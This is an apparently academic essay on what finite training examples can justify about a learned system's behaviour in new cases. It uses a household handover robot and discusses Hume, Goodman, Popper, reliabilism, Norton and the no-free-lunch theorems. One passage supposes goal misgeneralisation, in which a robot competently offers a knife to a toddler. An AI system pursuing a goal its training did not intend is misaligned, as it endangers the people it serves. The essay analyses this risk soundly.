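# What learning from examples can justify: the limits of machine learning as a basis for behaviour in new situations

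## The question and the terms it needs

In machine learning, engineers give a program examples of a task and have it work out a rule, instead of writing the rule themselves. Such rules now sort medical images, translate text and move robot arms. The number of examples is always finite, and the system then has to act in cases that were not among them. Philosophers, mathematicians and engineers have used quite different methods to ask what could justify trusting it in those cases, and it is not obvious that their answers fit together.

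A company wants its home robot to hand people things such as a mug, a pill box or a kitchen knife. Nobody can write down in full when a person is ready to take a knife, or how far to hold it out, so the company collects demonstrations. An operator steers the robot through a hundred handovers in each of fifty kitchens, and a learning program turns the five thousand recordings into a rule for when to approach, how to present the object and when to let go. The company then sells the robot for use in any kitchen. What could it truthfully say in the manual about how the robot will behave?

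The case is close to real. The robotics company 1X takes orders for a household humanoid, NEO, at $20,000. According to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, it probably can't do a chore that lasts more than thirty seconds alone. The Czech technology site Smartmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes a promotional video in which NEO walks up to a person, takes a mug from them and carries it to the kitchen. The first owners' robots do basic chores by themselves, but cooking is blocked. For other chores, an employee in a virtual-reality headset steers the robot remotely, and those sessions supply further training data. Fifty kitchens is also a realistic number, since *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) built a simulated training ground from the floor plans of fifty American homes.

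### Learning and testing

An *example* is an input together with the correct output or action for it. Here the input is what the robot's sensors register during a handover, and the action is what the operator made the robot do. (Each recording holds many examples, one per moment, but for simplicity we count each handover as one.) A *hypothesis* is a rule from inputs to outputs that the learner could return, such as "let go once the person pulls on the object" or "let go a second and a half after the person touches it". The *hypothesis class* is the set of all such rules. For a neural network, which is a formula with a very large number of adjustable weights, the class contains every rule that some setting of the weights would produce. A great many of those rules agree on all five thousand demonstrations but disagree on other inputs.

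A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer one of these rules over others that fit its examples equally well. Such a preference is not a defect, because a learner without one could not give any answer about a new case. *Machine Learning from Examples* (Datteri, Hosni and Tamburrini, 2005) adopts a precise textbook definition. The inductive bias of a learner $L$ is a minimal set of assertions $B$ such that, when $B$ is added to any training examples $E$ and any new input $x$, the learner's answer $L(x, E)$ follows by deduction.

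The same work has an example of a bias that is easy to miss. The designers of a small navigating robot wanted it to tune itself without prior knowledge of the world. Its movement is a weighted sum of a pull towards the goal, a push away from obstacles and some random wandering, and it adjusts the weights according to its progress. When it gets stuck among obstacles, one tuning strategy ("ballooning") strengthens the push and the wandering, which helps it get around a clump that has no way through. In a room of evenly spaced obstacles with gaps just wide enough to pass, ballooning may keep the robot too far from every gap to find one. The opposite strategy ("squeezing") suits that room. Somebody therefore has to choose a strategy by guessing what the room is like, and the robot's later experience helps only if the guess was right.

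*Adaptive behaviour* is behaviour that a system adjusts to circumstances on the basis of experience. A robot's makers may freeze its rule before sale, so that all the experience it learns from lies in the past, or the robot may continue to learn in the customer's home. In both cases the experience is finite, and something fixed in advance determines what the system learns from it.

For testing, one needs to say where the cases come from. A *distribution* is the set of probabilities with which a given source produces each kind of case: how often a mug, how often a knife, how often the receiver sits down or is left-handed. The *i.i.d. assumption* (for "independent and identically distributed") is the assumption that all cases, old and new, come independently from the same distribution. The *true error* of a rule $h$ is the probability that it is wrong on a fresh case from the distribution $D$:

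$$\mathrm{err}_D(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,h(x) \neq y\,].$$

Nobody can observe this number, but the makers can compute the *test error*, the share of errors on examples held back from training. If they hold back a thousand of the five thousand handovers and the robot gets twelve wrong, the test error is 1.2%. *Generalisation* is success on cases outside the training examples, and *overfitting* is fitting the training examples in a way that does worse on new cases. For instance, a learner may use a feature that is irrelevant to the task but happens to separate the training examples.

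What a test shows about generalisation depends on which examples are held back. If the makers hold back twenty handovers from each kitchen, they test the system on new handovers in familiar kitchens. If they hold back ten whole kitchens, they test it on new kitchens, but for that purpose the sample is closer to ten than to a thousand. The hundred handovers in one kitchen share a counter, a ceiling lamp and probably a receiver, so they are not independent draws from the world's handovers. Readers can easily miss the choice of what to hold back when the result is reported as a single percentage. Nasiriany and colleagues tested four learning methods in the simulated kitchens they had used for training. The best method completed 43.0% of single-skill tasks, 9.6% of multi-step tasks that were in its training data, and 4.4% of multi-step tasks that were not. Because the kitchens were the same ones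 used in training, the drop from 9.6% to 4.4% reflects new tasks and gives no information about new kitchens.

### The premise behind a good test result

Suppose the test goes well. Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, start from the manual. One would like it to state that the robot is "guaranteed to behave so-and-so if normal operational conditions are fulfilled", and they argue that the makers may be in no position to write this. (Their larger subject is who answers for the damage when a learning robot causes some.)

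The robot does about as well on test examples held back from training as on the training examples, and its makers take this as evidence that it will do well on all unobserved cases. But a rule can overfit both sets, so the inference also depends on the hypothesis that both are representative of the task. That hypothesis is itself a claim about unobserved cases. Marino and Tamburrini conclude that justifying it appears to be as hard as justifying the conclusions that people and scientists draw from experience, the difficulty David Hume raised in the eighteenth century.

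Datteri and colleagues had explained a year earlier why collecting more data, adding another test or pointing to the robot's record may not resolve the problem. More data may bring more noise and more coincidental regularities. An additional validation set, which engineers use to prune parts of a rule that don't improve its performance, helps only if it is more representative than the training set, so the same doubt applies to it. A record of past success supports a forecast only if the future resembles the past, which was the point at issue.

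They also consider stating what makes a set of examples representative, and their point about this seems to me the most specific to machine learning. Experts can usually pick out telling examples of a concept but often cannot state the criteria they use, and engineers turn to learning from examples when such criteria are hard to find. The makers of the handover robot collected demonstrations because they could not write the rule. Not knowing the rule also makes it hard for them to list which features of a kitchen, or of a person, the fifty kitchens needed to cover.

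Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini (2008), in *Learning robots interacting with humans*, extend the analysis to various such background hypotheses, all conjectural. They trace the limits on anyone's ability to predict and control a personal robot's behaviour to these hypotheses. Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, separate two inferences. The machine infers a rule from examples, and people infer that the place where they will use the rule resembles the places where they tested it. The test result applies to the new place only if the human inference is sound. That inference can be modest (the next kitchen will be similar) or ambitious (kitchens in general are similar), and a company that sells the robot for any kitchen needs the ambitious one.

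I think this argument gives less reason to distrust learned systems in particular than it may seem to. The premise behind learned systems is as hard to justify as any induction, but no harder than the premises behind bridges and vaccines. The argument does show that "98.8% correct on held-back examples" is incomplete evidence, and it identifies the missing part, which people can examine in pieces. For example, the floor plans in *RoboCasa365* come from homes listed on the property site Zillow, and one can measure whether the kitchens in those homes resemble American kitchens in general, or kitchens in Naples. Any resemblance in features nobody thought to measure remains a conjecture.

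Marino and Tamburrini raise a further concern that better sampling would not remove. Even a mathematical guarantee that errors are rare would not show how serious those errors are, because a splash of tea and a dropped knife each count as one error in an error rate.

### Ways for the premise to fail

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution of the training examples and that of the cases the system encounters in use. *Robotic Manipulation via Imitation Learning* (2025), a survey of robots that learn from demonstrations, lists what can change even within a single task: the object's appearance, shape and position, the lighting, the background, distracting objects nearby, and the robot's own body. It describes overfitting in the field as evident and generalisation as an unresolved issue.

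The robot causes some shifts itself. It has learned a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, and its actions affect which cases it meets next. If it holds the mug out ten centimetres too low, the person bends down to reach it, which may not have happened in any of the demonstrations.

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in the conditions of use. Suppose every receiver in the fifty kitchens had a firm hold within a second and a half. Elapsed time then predicts when to let go as well as the pull on the gripper does. A robot that learned to rely on elapsed time passes every test in those kitchens but drops the mug when someone takes longer to grip it.

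*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a system behaves competently in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its training was meant to teach. Suppose every receiver in the robot's demonstrations was an adult who had asked for the object. The demonstrations then fit "give people what they ask for" and "put the object into the nearest hand" equally well. In a house with a toddler, the robot might carry a knife across the room, steer round the chairs and offer it to the child handle first, performing each movement correctly.

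*Abstention* means declining to answer or act on a case. For example, the robot sets the mug down on the counter or asks what to do. Blocking NEO from cooking has a similar effect, but the manufacturer set that limit in advance. A robot that abstains on its own has to recognise when to do so. If it learned this in the same fifty kitchens, we again have to ask whether its examples were representative.

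### What the manual might claim

Three different promises tend to hide inside the sentence "the robot hands over objects safely". In order of strength, they are:

1. On average, the robot does well in cases from the same source as its training examples.
2. It also does well when conditions change.
3. It will do well in this particular case, with this knife and this person.

A low test error directly supports the average claim, provided that the held-back cases come from the source in question. It does not by itself support the claim about changed conditions, which requires some reason to think that what the robot relies on stays the same when the kitchen changes.

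A test result that holds on average may not hold for a particular case. Suppose that twelve receivers in a thousand have a tremor, and that the robot's twelve errors in a thousand handovers were with exactly those receivers. The robot's average success rate is 98.8%, but it fails every time for a customer with a tremor. The average is a sound basis for predicting a case only if all we know about the case is that it came from the source. A customer who knows she has a tremor knows more than that, so she can't rely on the average to predict how her own handover will go.

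Saying that success is not guaranteed is also different from predicting failure. The first means that the robot would fail in some situation compatible with everything its makers know, and the second means that the customer's kitchen is such a situation. Marino and Tamburrini claim only that, after good test results, poor performance on unobserved cases "cannot be excluded". It is a mistake to infer from this that the robot will fail. The manufacturer makes a similar mistake in inferring that the robot works because nobody has shown that it fails.

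An experiment helps to keep the two apart. For *π0.5* (2025), Black, Brown and colleagues at the company Physical Intelligence trained versions of a household robot's control system on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. They held the number of distinct training samples constant, so that only the variety of places changed, and tested every version in mock homes absent from the training data. Performance generally rose with the number of locations, and the version with 104 did about as well as a comparison model trained on data from the test homes themselves. In three real homes that were also new to it, the full system consistently succeeded in putting dishes in sinks and laundry in baskets, though no theorem had guaranteed this or the earlier results.

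The result also doesn't guarantee that the robot would succeed in a fourth home. The company tested its own system, with ten trials per task and a score that gave credit for partly finished jobs, and the robot still had persistent trouble with things like unfamiliar drawer handles. The result depended on training data from other robots, the web and other sources, as well as data from the 104 locations. When Black and colleagues left out this other data, performance was significantly worse, even for a version that had trained in the test homes. A manual that cited only the number of kitchens would therefore leave out part of the basis for its claim.

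Four kinds of evidence bear on what may go in the manual. Philosophical argument comes first because it concerns whether anything could justify a conclusion about unobserved cases from observed ones. Mathematical proof comes second, and provides exact guarantees and impossibility results under assumptions that can be stated and inspected. The third kind is controlled experiments, in which researchers change the conditions on purpose and measure what happens. The fourth is records of systems in use, under conditions nobody arranged. The question of whether to sell the robot comes at the end, since the answer also depends on how much harm a dropped knife would do and who would bear it.

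## Philosophical arguments about inference from examples

David Hume set out the difficulty in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and again in a shorter work of 1748. He wrote about bread that has nourished people and a sun that has risen every day so far, but his argument carries over to the handover robot:

1. The robot succeeded in nearly all of a thousand held-back handovers, and the company concludes that it will succeed in nearly all the handovers nobody has observed. The observations don't entail this. The inference needs a further premise, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.
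2. The company could support that premise by logic alone or by experience.
3. Logic alone does not support it. One can describe, without contradiction, a world in which the resemblance stops tomorrow, or at the door of the fifty-first kitchen.
4. Experience shows at most that cases which were once unobserved turned out to resemble earlier ones. To conclude that the cases still unobserved will do so too is to infer from observed to unobserved cases again, which by step 1 needs the premise in question.
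5. So neither logic nor experience supports the premise without assuming it.

*Values in Machine Learning* separates two ways in which induction differs from deduction: it doesn't guarantee a true conclusion, and it differs in what could justify it. Hume was concerned with the second. A manual could allow for some errors by predicting that 98.8% of unobserved handovers will succeed, rather than all of them, but the five steps apply equally to both predictions.

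Adding "probably" to the conclusion doesn't help much either. The philosopher of science John Norton argues in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* that someone who measures inductive support by probabilities still has to justify the rule that support behaves like a probability. Justifying that rule by a second rule would require a third to justify the second, and so on without end. Hume thought people made such inferences out of habit and would carry on whatever philosophers told them, and he did not advise anyone to stop.

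### Resemblance in which respect?

Even if the company assumes that new cases will resemble old ones, it has not assumed anything definite, as Nelson Goodman showed in the middle of the twentieth century. A thing is "grue" if it is green and first examined before some future time $T$, or blue and not examined before $T$. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Emeralds first examined after $T$ will be green if they resemble the old ones in being green, but blue if they resemble them in being grue.

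The same construction works for any learner. Let $h$ be the rule that the robot's makers hope it has learned, and let $S$ be any set of inputs that includes all their examples, the held-back ones among them. Define a second rule:

$$h^*(x) = \begin{cases} h(x) & \text{if } x \in S,\\ \text{some other action} & \text{if } x \notin S.\end{cases}$$

The two rules have the same training and test error, but they give different outputs for every input outside $S$. Holding back more examples doesn't distinguish them, because $S$ can be large enough to include those as well. Assuming that the future will resemble the past doesn't distinguish them either, because that assumption is consistent with both the kind of resemblance $h$ requires and the kind $h^*$ requires.

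Goodman argued that whether a definition looks artificial depends on the words one starts with. To us, $h^*$ and "grue" look artificial because their definitions mention a set of inputs or a date. But let "bleen" mean blue if examined before $T$ and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if examined before $T$, and bleen otherwise", and would think "green" was the word whose definition mentioned a date. A learning program has no vocabulary of this kind, but its input encoding and network architecture make some rules easy for it to learn and others hard, and people choose both.

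The rival rules can be ordinary rather than contrived. "Let go when the person pulls" and "let go after a second and a half" gave the same result in all fifty kitchens. Spelda and Stritecky point to research on real networks that learn patterns which predict the right answer very well but which people cannot recognise at all. A network may therefore treat two cases as similar when no engineer would have thought of comparing them.

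Hume and Goodman together show that everyone who relies on a learned rule assumes something that the examples don't contain. The no-free-lunch theorems are a related mathematical result. Hume and Goodman's arguments don't show that any particular assumption is false, or how likely the robot is to drop a mug. They apply equally to the robot's first day in a strange kitchen and to tomorrow's sunrise, so they can't help anyone decide which of the two deserves more trust. The company needs an answer to Hume that also helps with that decision, and the best-known answers differ considerably in how much they help.

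### Popper: refutation without confirmation

Karl Popper accepted Hume's argument and concluded that science can do without induction. No number of successful handovers proves that the robot always succeeds, but one dropped mug disproves it by deduction. On Popper's account, scientists guess at a hypothesis, deduce its consequences and try hard to refute it. He called a hypothesis "corroborated" if it survives. Corroboration describes how the hypothesis has fared in tests so far, and Popper denied that it makes the hypothesis probable.

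Much of machine learning looks like falsification from the outside. Training discards rules that fit the examples badly, and a test on held-back examples is a further attempt at refutation. *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) develops the comparison, although it concedes that a process of falsification as a whole proceeds inductively even if its core argument is deductive. The comparison is also loose for error rates. Twelve errors in a thousand handovers do not contradict the claim that the true error rate is 20%. That result would be extremely improbable if the claim were true, but to count the claim as refuted, one has to decide beforehand how improbable a result must be to reject it.

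Goodman's pairs are a harder problem, because both rules have passed every test so far. Popper preferred hypotheses that are easier to refute, and used the number of adjustable parameters as a guide to how easy that is. The philosopher Michael Strevens discusses Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni's counterexample in *Special Issue III* (Harman, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2009), a journal symposium on their book *Reliable Reasoning* (2007). Straight lines, $y = ax + b$, have two adjustable parameters, and three points are usually enough to show that no straight line fits. Sine curves of the form $y = a \sin bx$ also have two, but some curve in that family wiggles fast enough to fit almost any set of points. We therefore can't tell how easy a hypothesis is to refute by counting its parameters.

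The philosopher Wesley Salmon pressed the most serious objection, which concerns action. Suppose the company can ship either the robot that survived its tests or an untested prototype. Popper held that it is rational to act on the best-tested theory. If the tests are a reason to expect fewer dropped mugs next month, then corroboration is confirmation under another name. If they are not, it is hard to see what is wrong with shipping the prototype. Popper replied that nothing could be more rational than relying on what has stood up to criticism, and that nobody should also ask for a promise of success. That may be consistent, but a customer who asks whether the robot will hold on to the knife learns only that nobody has yet shown it won't.

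### Reliabilism: trusting a method for its reliability

Harman and Kulkarni seek to justify an inductive method by its reliability, meaning the statistical likelihood that its conclusions are correct. On a popular alternative view, people justify a method by adjusting their methods and particular judgements to each other until the two agree, a state philosophers call "reflective equilibrium". Harman and Kulkarni object that the results of this process are fragile and unreliable.

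This is a form of reliabilism, the theory that a belief is warranted if a reliable process produced it. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that most people already take this attitude to machine learning without saying so, which would explain why they adopt systems whose workings they can't inspect. Duran (2023), in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, defends a version of the theory on which we can have reason to believe an algorithm's output without seeing how it was computed.

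Harman and Kulkarni give a mathematical answer to the question of how anyone could establish a method's reliability without the inference that Hume questioned. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that, for suitably limited hypothesis classes, a learner that picks the rule with the fewest errors on enough examples will very probably choose one that performs nearly as well as the best rule in the class. This holds for any distribution, known or unknown, provided that the examples and the new cases are drawn independently from the same one (the i.i.d. assumption).

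The statistician Glenn Shafer doubts that many applications satisfy the assumption that the order of the examples does not matter. He traces this doubt to 1703, when Leibniz answered a letter from Jacob Bernoulli. Bernoulli had written that if he observed a great many pairs of a young and an old person, and the young one outlived the old one 1000 times and died first 500 times, he could safely call the first outcome twice as probable as the second. Leibniz replied that new diseases attack mankind, and that no number of observed deaths limits how things may vary in future. Shafer adds that the data sets researchers use to compare learning methods generally fail statistical tests of this assumption, so researchers routinely shuffle the data first. Shuffling spreads any drift evenly over the training and test examples, but researchers cannot include future cases in the shuffle.

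Harman and Kulkarni reply that some applications, such as reading handwritten postal codes, come close enough to meeting the i.i.d. assumption, and that slow change does little harm. Shafer thinks learning methods often succeed because they need less than that assumption. The mix of inputs can change as long as the relation between an input and its correct output stays fairly stable. If customers ask for more knives and fewer mugs than the people in the demonstrations did, the relation between a pull on the gripper and a firm hold may well stay the same. It may change with a customer whose hand trembles, since she can tug at a mug before she has hold of it.

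Her case raises a difficulty that Shafer illustrates with a juror. The two sides in a trial present quite different series of past cases to which the present one might belong, and the juror has to choose between them. The robot's 98.8% over all handovers and its 0% with people who have a tremor likewise describe the same method. The rule "trust a method as far as it is reliable" cannot be applied until someone has decided which series the customer belongs to, and Shafer remarks that machine learning methods seem to offer no help with that choice.

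Strevens objects that this approach justifies methods but never the beliefs they produce. A traveller about to board an aircraft wants good reason to believe the aerodynamic theory behind its design. According to Strevens, the learning theorist can tell her only that the theory came from a method that will eventually lead to the truth. Harman and Kulkarni reply that he has confused their theory, which concerns the next few items, with another that concerns what happens in the limit of endless data. In their view, the examples and the features of a new case together give a kind of evidential support to a particular answer about that case. This reply meets the complaint about the long run, but the support is still only as good as the assumption that the new case comes from the same source as the examples.

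The philosopher Paul Thagard questions whether reliability is the right goal. He could gather evidence that everything in his study weighs less than 100 kilograms, and the conclusion would be very reliable but pointless. We also want to understand why things happen and to reach conclusions we can use. A robot that put every object down on the counter would never drop a knife into anyone's hand, but it would not be very useful. Harman and Kulkarni accept much of this. They note that their mathematics can weight some errors more heavily than others, and they say they never meant it as a complete theory of induction.

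### Norton: facts about the domain

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two inferences. In the first, some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do. In the second, some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do. Both follow the same rule, which infers from some samples to all, but chemistry textbooks rely on inferences like the first, while the second is fragile. Norton argues that restricting the rule to "uniform" kinds of thing does not explain the difference unless we can mention facts about bismuth or wax, because without them "uniform" means only "such that the rule works".

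The melting point of a few samples of bismuth is a better guide to other samples than the melting point of a few samples of wax, because bismuth is a chemical element and "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Samples of an element generally share their physical properties, though there are exceptions such as sulphur, which has several forms with different melting points. Norton concludes that facts about a particular domain justify an induction, whether or not the person making the inference knows them, and that no rule of inference works in every domain.

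If the company relies on a specific fact, it can investigate that fact, whereas nobody knows how to judge the reliability of a general rule such as "what worked in the sample will work elsewhere" across all subjects. For instance, letting go when someone pulls on the mug relies on the fact that people who pull on a mug usually have hold of it. Engineers can check that with children, people who have a tremor and people wearing oven gloves. No comparable fact supports letting go after a second and a half. The company therefore has a reason to prefer the first rule, although all five thousand demonstrations fit both. Neither Popper nor the reliabilists could offer such a reason in reply to Goodman.

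The objection is that somebody had to learn the licensing fact, presumably by induction, and that this induction needed a licence too. Norton agrees that there is a regress but thinks it much less harmful than the regress of rules justifying rules. Tracing it back means giving the reasons for one belief after another, which scientists do anyway. He says the chains of reasons might end harmlessly in brute facts of experience or might go in a circle, and he claims only that nobody has shown the difficulty to be fatal. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) describes a similar attitude in machine learning, where some researchers set aside the search for an ultimate justification and study how a learner can best proceed from what it already knows.

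For an engineer, the shortage of suitable facts is probably a bigger problem than the regress. Norton insists in his later work that the licensing facts must be true. "Kitchen" is much more like "wax" than like "bismuth", because kitchens share a purpose and not much else. Norton's theory also requires local knowledge, but as Datteri and colleagues observed, people turn to learning from examples when they can't state what matters in the task. Engineers therefore tend to use learning where they have the least local knowledge.

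### Habits of similarity

W. V. Quine answered the "grue" problem by arguing that "green" names a natural kind and "grue" does not. He held that people are born with a rough sense of which things are alike, and that natural selection fitted this sense to the world. Creatures whose sense of similarity led them to wrong predictions tended to die before reproducing. Norton objects that there is no universal account of natural kinds, and that in practice scientists identify them from the central terms of their current theories.

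Quine knew that he was using one well-supported induction, Darwin's theory, to defend induction, and the circularity did not trouble him. It is harder to dismiss the objection that selection can only favour habits that were useful in the conditions in which it took place. Human eyes, for example, developed for use in air, and divers regularly misjudge size and distance under water. Goodman's example shows the problem most clearly. If one line of creatures always expects green emeralds and another expects blue ones after $T$, the two behave identically until $T$. They have therefore left equally many descendants, and we cannot tell from their history which will do better afterwards.

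A neural network has no ancestors of this kind, but its designers do. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) argues that researchers' beliefs, which they form from experiments and from talking to each other, affect how they structure and train a model. It describes biological evolution, human culture and science as a single learning system that gives the model its inductive bias, and offers this as a reason why current methods work so much better than theory would suggest. If that is right, the biases of today's networks have a track record, but only on the tasks researchers used to choose between designs. Success at labelling photographs from the web, for example, is little evidence of how the same design will handle a wet knife near a three-year-old.

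### The material theory applied to neural networks

Spelda and Stritecky, in *Why and How to Construct an Epistemic Justification of Machine Learning?*, try to use Norton's theory to justify what neural networks learn. A large network has enough adjustable weights to memorise its training examples, yet it often learns a rule that also works on new cases from the same distribution. Engineers constrain the network to avoid needlessly complicated rules, and the usual explanation is that simpler rules generalise better. Spelda and Stritecky reject this as a justification because knowing that simplicity is a good guide everywhere would require facts about places one has not observed, which brings back Hume's circle. They make the same objection to explanations that appeal to compression, the idea that the best rule keeps the least information about the examples.

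Their alternative relies on the "lottery ticket hypothesis", which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2019. It holds that a large network contains a much smaller one, the "winning ticket", that generalises about as well when trained by itself. To find the ticket, engineers train the large network, remove the connections with the smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to about their starting values, train again, and repeat. The starting weights matter too, because the ticket does not match the large network's performance if the engineers give its connections new random starting weights.

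Spelda and Stritecky read this as a case of what Norton described. A human expert first picks a general-purpose architecture because it has worked on similar problems in other domains, so any confidence in it comes from those domains. Removing connections then fits the network to the facts of its own domain, as they appear in the training data. The risk moves from a general scheme to local facts, and these facts justify the rule the network ends up with.

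They attach an important condition, which is that the examples and the new cases have to meet the i.i.d. assumption or something close to it. Where conditions change, the local facts become unstable and Norton's theory no longer supplies a justification. (For that situation they turn to Gerhard Schurz's meta-induction, a strategy that weights competing methods by their past success.)

It's doubtful that the argument achieves much even where the condition holds. Norton's fact about chemical elements covers all samples, including those nobody has tested, whereas pruning fits a network to facts about the training data. In the fifty kitchens, everyone had a firm hold within a second and a half, and a pruned network could rely on that fact as easily as on the pull. Extending the rule to other kitchens relies on the assumption that they come from the same distribution. That assumption seems to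 be what justifies the inference, and the network did not learn it from the data.

Machine learning relies on a human inference about unobserved cases, which Spelda and Stritecky distinguished from the machine's inference in their earlier survey. Theorems that assume i.i.d. cases can't justify this human inference, because the claim that the cases are i.i.d. is itself an inference about unobserved ones.

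The system may give no warning when the human inference is wrong. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, points out that a factor missing from a model does not widen the model's error bars, because the model does not represent it. One of his examples is a clinical prediction model that does well on the patients it was built for and on similar groups elsewhere, but does worse when a hospital uses it on a population with a different range of disease severity. Checks on the original patients could not have revealed this problem.

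Some inferences are easier to check than others. Spelda and Stritecky discuss astronomers who combine signals from widely separated radio telescopes and use learning methods to fill in the gaps. The methods learn what images tend to look like from artificial pictures or pictures taken on Earth, and nobody can travel to the distant object to compare it with the result. They also discuss systems that face an opponent, who studies the test conditions and deliberately produces inputs unlike them. The robot company has neither problem to the same degree. Its engineers can visit a kitchen in Naples, measure how people there take hold of a mug, and find out whether their assumption was wrong, at least about that kitchen.

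## Proofs that no learner succeeds without assumptions

Hume and Goodman argued that past cases alone give no reason to prefer one prediction about new cases over another. One can check this for a small enough problem by listing every possibility.

Suppose the robot registers only whether the person in a handover is pulling on the object, whether the object is sharp, and whether the person is seated. These three yes-or-no facts give $2^3 = 8$ possible inputs, and the correct action for each is either to let go or to hold on. The demonstrations cover five of the eight. The operator held on in the four inputs without a pull, and let go when a standing person pulled on a blunt object. The three remaining inputs are a seated person pulling on a blunt object, a standing person pulling on a sharp one, and a seated person pulling on a sharp one.

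Either action could be correct for each of these three, so $2^3 = 8$ labellings of the unseen inputs agree with the demonstrations. The table shows how two learners score against all eight. Learner A lets go whenever the person pulls, and Learner B does the same unless the object is sharp.

| Seated, blunt | Standing, sharp | Seated, sharp | A gets right | B gets right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
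| let go | let go | let go | 3 | 1 |
| let go | let go | hold on | 2 | 2 |
| let go | hold on | let go | 2 | 2 |
| let go | hold on | hold on | 1 | 3 |
| hold on | let go | let go | 2 | 0 |
| hold on | let go | hold on | 1 | 1 |
| hold on | hold on | let go | 1 | 1 |
| hold on | hold on | hold on | 0 | 2 |

Both columns add up to 12 out of a possible 24, and any other learner would get the same total. For each of the three unseen inputs, letting go is correct in four of the eight labellings and holding on is correct in the other four, so the learner is right in exactly four, whichever it predicts. The total is therefore $4 + 4 + 4 = 12$. This argument doesn't depend on how the learner makes its predictions, so it applies to a neural network, a coin toss and a program that does the opposite of whatever the examples suggest.

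Learning the outcome after each prediction doesn't help either. In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) imagine someone who guesses each morning whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it tasted on earlier days. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible strategies. Each strategy is right on all three days in exactly one history and wrong on all three in exactly one other.

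In general, with $n$ possible inputs, $k$ possible outputs and $m$ labelled inputs, $k^{n-m}$ rules fit the examples, and at any unseen input each output is correct under exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of them. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate this with rules that map each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range. A learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict where 0 goes. Most people would say 0, but the rule $x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$, with arithmetic that wraps round at 19, also fits the three examples and sends 0 to 9. About 288 quintillion rules fit the examples, and each of the nineteen possible answers is correct under about 15 quintillion of them.

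David Wolpert published the general theorem in 1996. He restates it in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (Wolpert, 2021). Let $f$ range over all possible correct rules, let $m$ be the number of training examples, and let $c$ be the learner's error on inputs outside the training examples. Then for a broad range of ways to measure error, the sum

$$\sum_f P(c \mid f, m)$$

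is the same for every learning algorithm. With two possible outputs and errors simply counted, the average error is one half. A notorious consequence concerns cross-validation, in which engineers hold back parts of their examples in turn and choose the learner that makes the fewest errors on them. "Anti-cross-validation" chooses the learner that makes the most, and over all $f$ it does just as well.

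Wolpert's theorem measures error only on inputs that were not among the training examples. True error, as most of learning theory defines it, also counts the training inputs, so a robot that keeps meeting the same few situations could have a low true error by remembering them. But the problem remains for true error, as shown by a textbook version of the theorem by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite. For every learner trained on no more than half of the possible inputs, there is a task on which its expected error is at least a quarter, although some other learner would make no errors.

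### What the average assumes

A plain average over the eight labellings gives each of them the same weight, which amounts to tossing a fair coin to decide the correct action for each unseen input. In such a world, what the robot should do when a seated person pulls on a mug has no connection with what it should do when a standing person does, so it is not surprising that all learners do equally badly. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote a 1995 paper by Rao and colleagues, who described it as a universe "in which learning is impossible".

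Weighting all rules equally also puts nearly all the weight on rules without any pattern. We can write the correct actions for $n$ inputs as a string of $n$ zeros and ones. There are $2^n$ such strings, but fewer than $2^{n-10}$ descriptions shorter than $n - 10$ bits. So fewer than one string in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits, even if $n$ is a million. This small minority includes any rule that an engineer could explain to a colleague.

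Wolpert denies that the theorem depends on believing that all rules are equally likely in the real world. He treats the uniform average as a tool for finding out what can be guaranteed about a learner in advance. He also points out that saying the real world isn't uniform gives no reason to choose one learner over another, because there are many ways of not being uniform. If one averages over all possible weightings of the rules, instead of over the rules themselves, the learners again perform equally well on average.

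Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this only raises the same question again, since giving every weighting equal weight needs a reason just as giving every rule equal weight did. They also doubt that it makes sense to speak of the probability of a learning problem, as though nature drew problems at random. Their argument seems stronger here. Wolpert is right that non-uniformity by itself doesn't select a learner, but the claim that all learners are equivalent depends on the average, which nobody has justified.

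A weaker claim does not depend on an average. For any learner that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other learner does well. The fifth row of the table is such a situation for learner B, which gets nothing right while A gets two out of three. Any reason to expect the robot to fail in fewer than half of all new situations therefore has to come from something other than the company's recordings, but the company should not conclude that it will fail in half of them.

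### Learning the bias from earlier problems

A preference for smooth or simple rules has worked well for engineers on thousands of other problems, so perhaps they can learn the inductive bias itself from examples. Machine learning researchers call this meta-learning.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting applies when each whole problem is treated as a single input and its complete solution as the label. In the three-bit example, a solution is one of $2^8 = 256$ rules. Suppose the engineers have worked through ten such problems and know the correct rule for each in full, which is more than anyone knows in practice. An eleventh problem is then an unseen input with 256 possible labels, each correct in equally many of the possible continuations. In general, if $N$ problems each have $k^n$ possible solutions and the learner knows the first $m$, then $k^{(N-m)n}$ continuations remain,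 and exactly $k^{(N-m-1)n}$ of them assign any given solution to the next problem. So even if simple rules were correct in all ten problems, a simple rule need not be correct in the eleventh.

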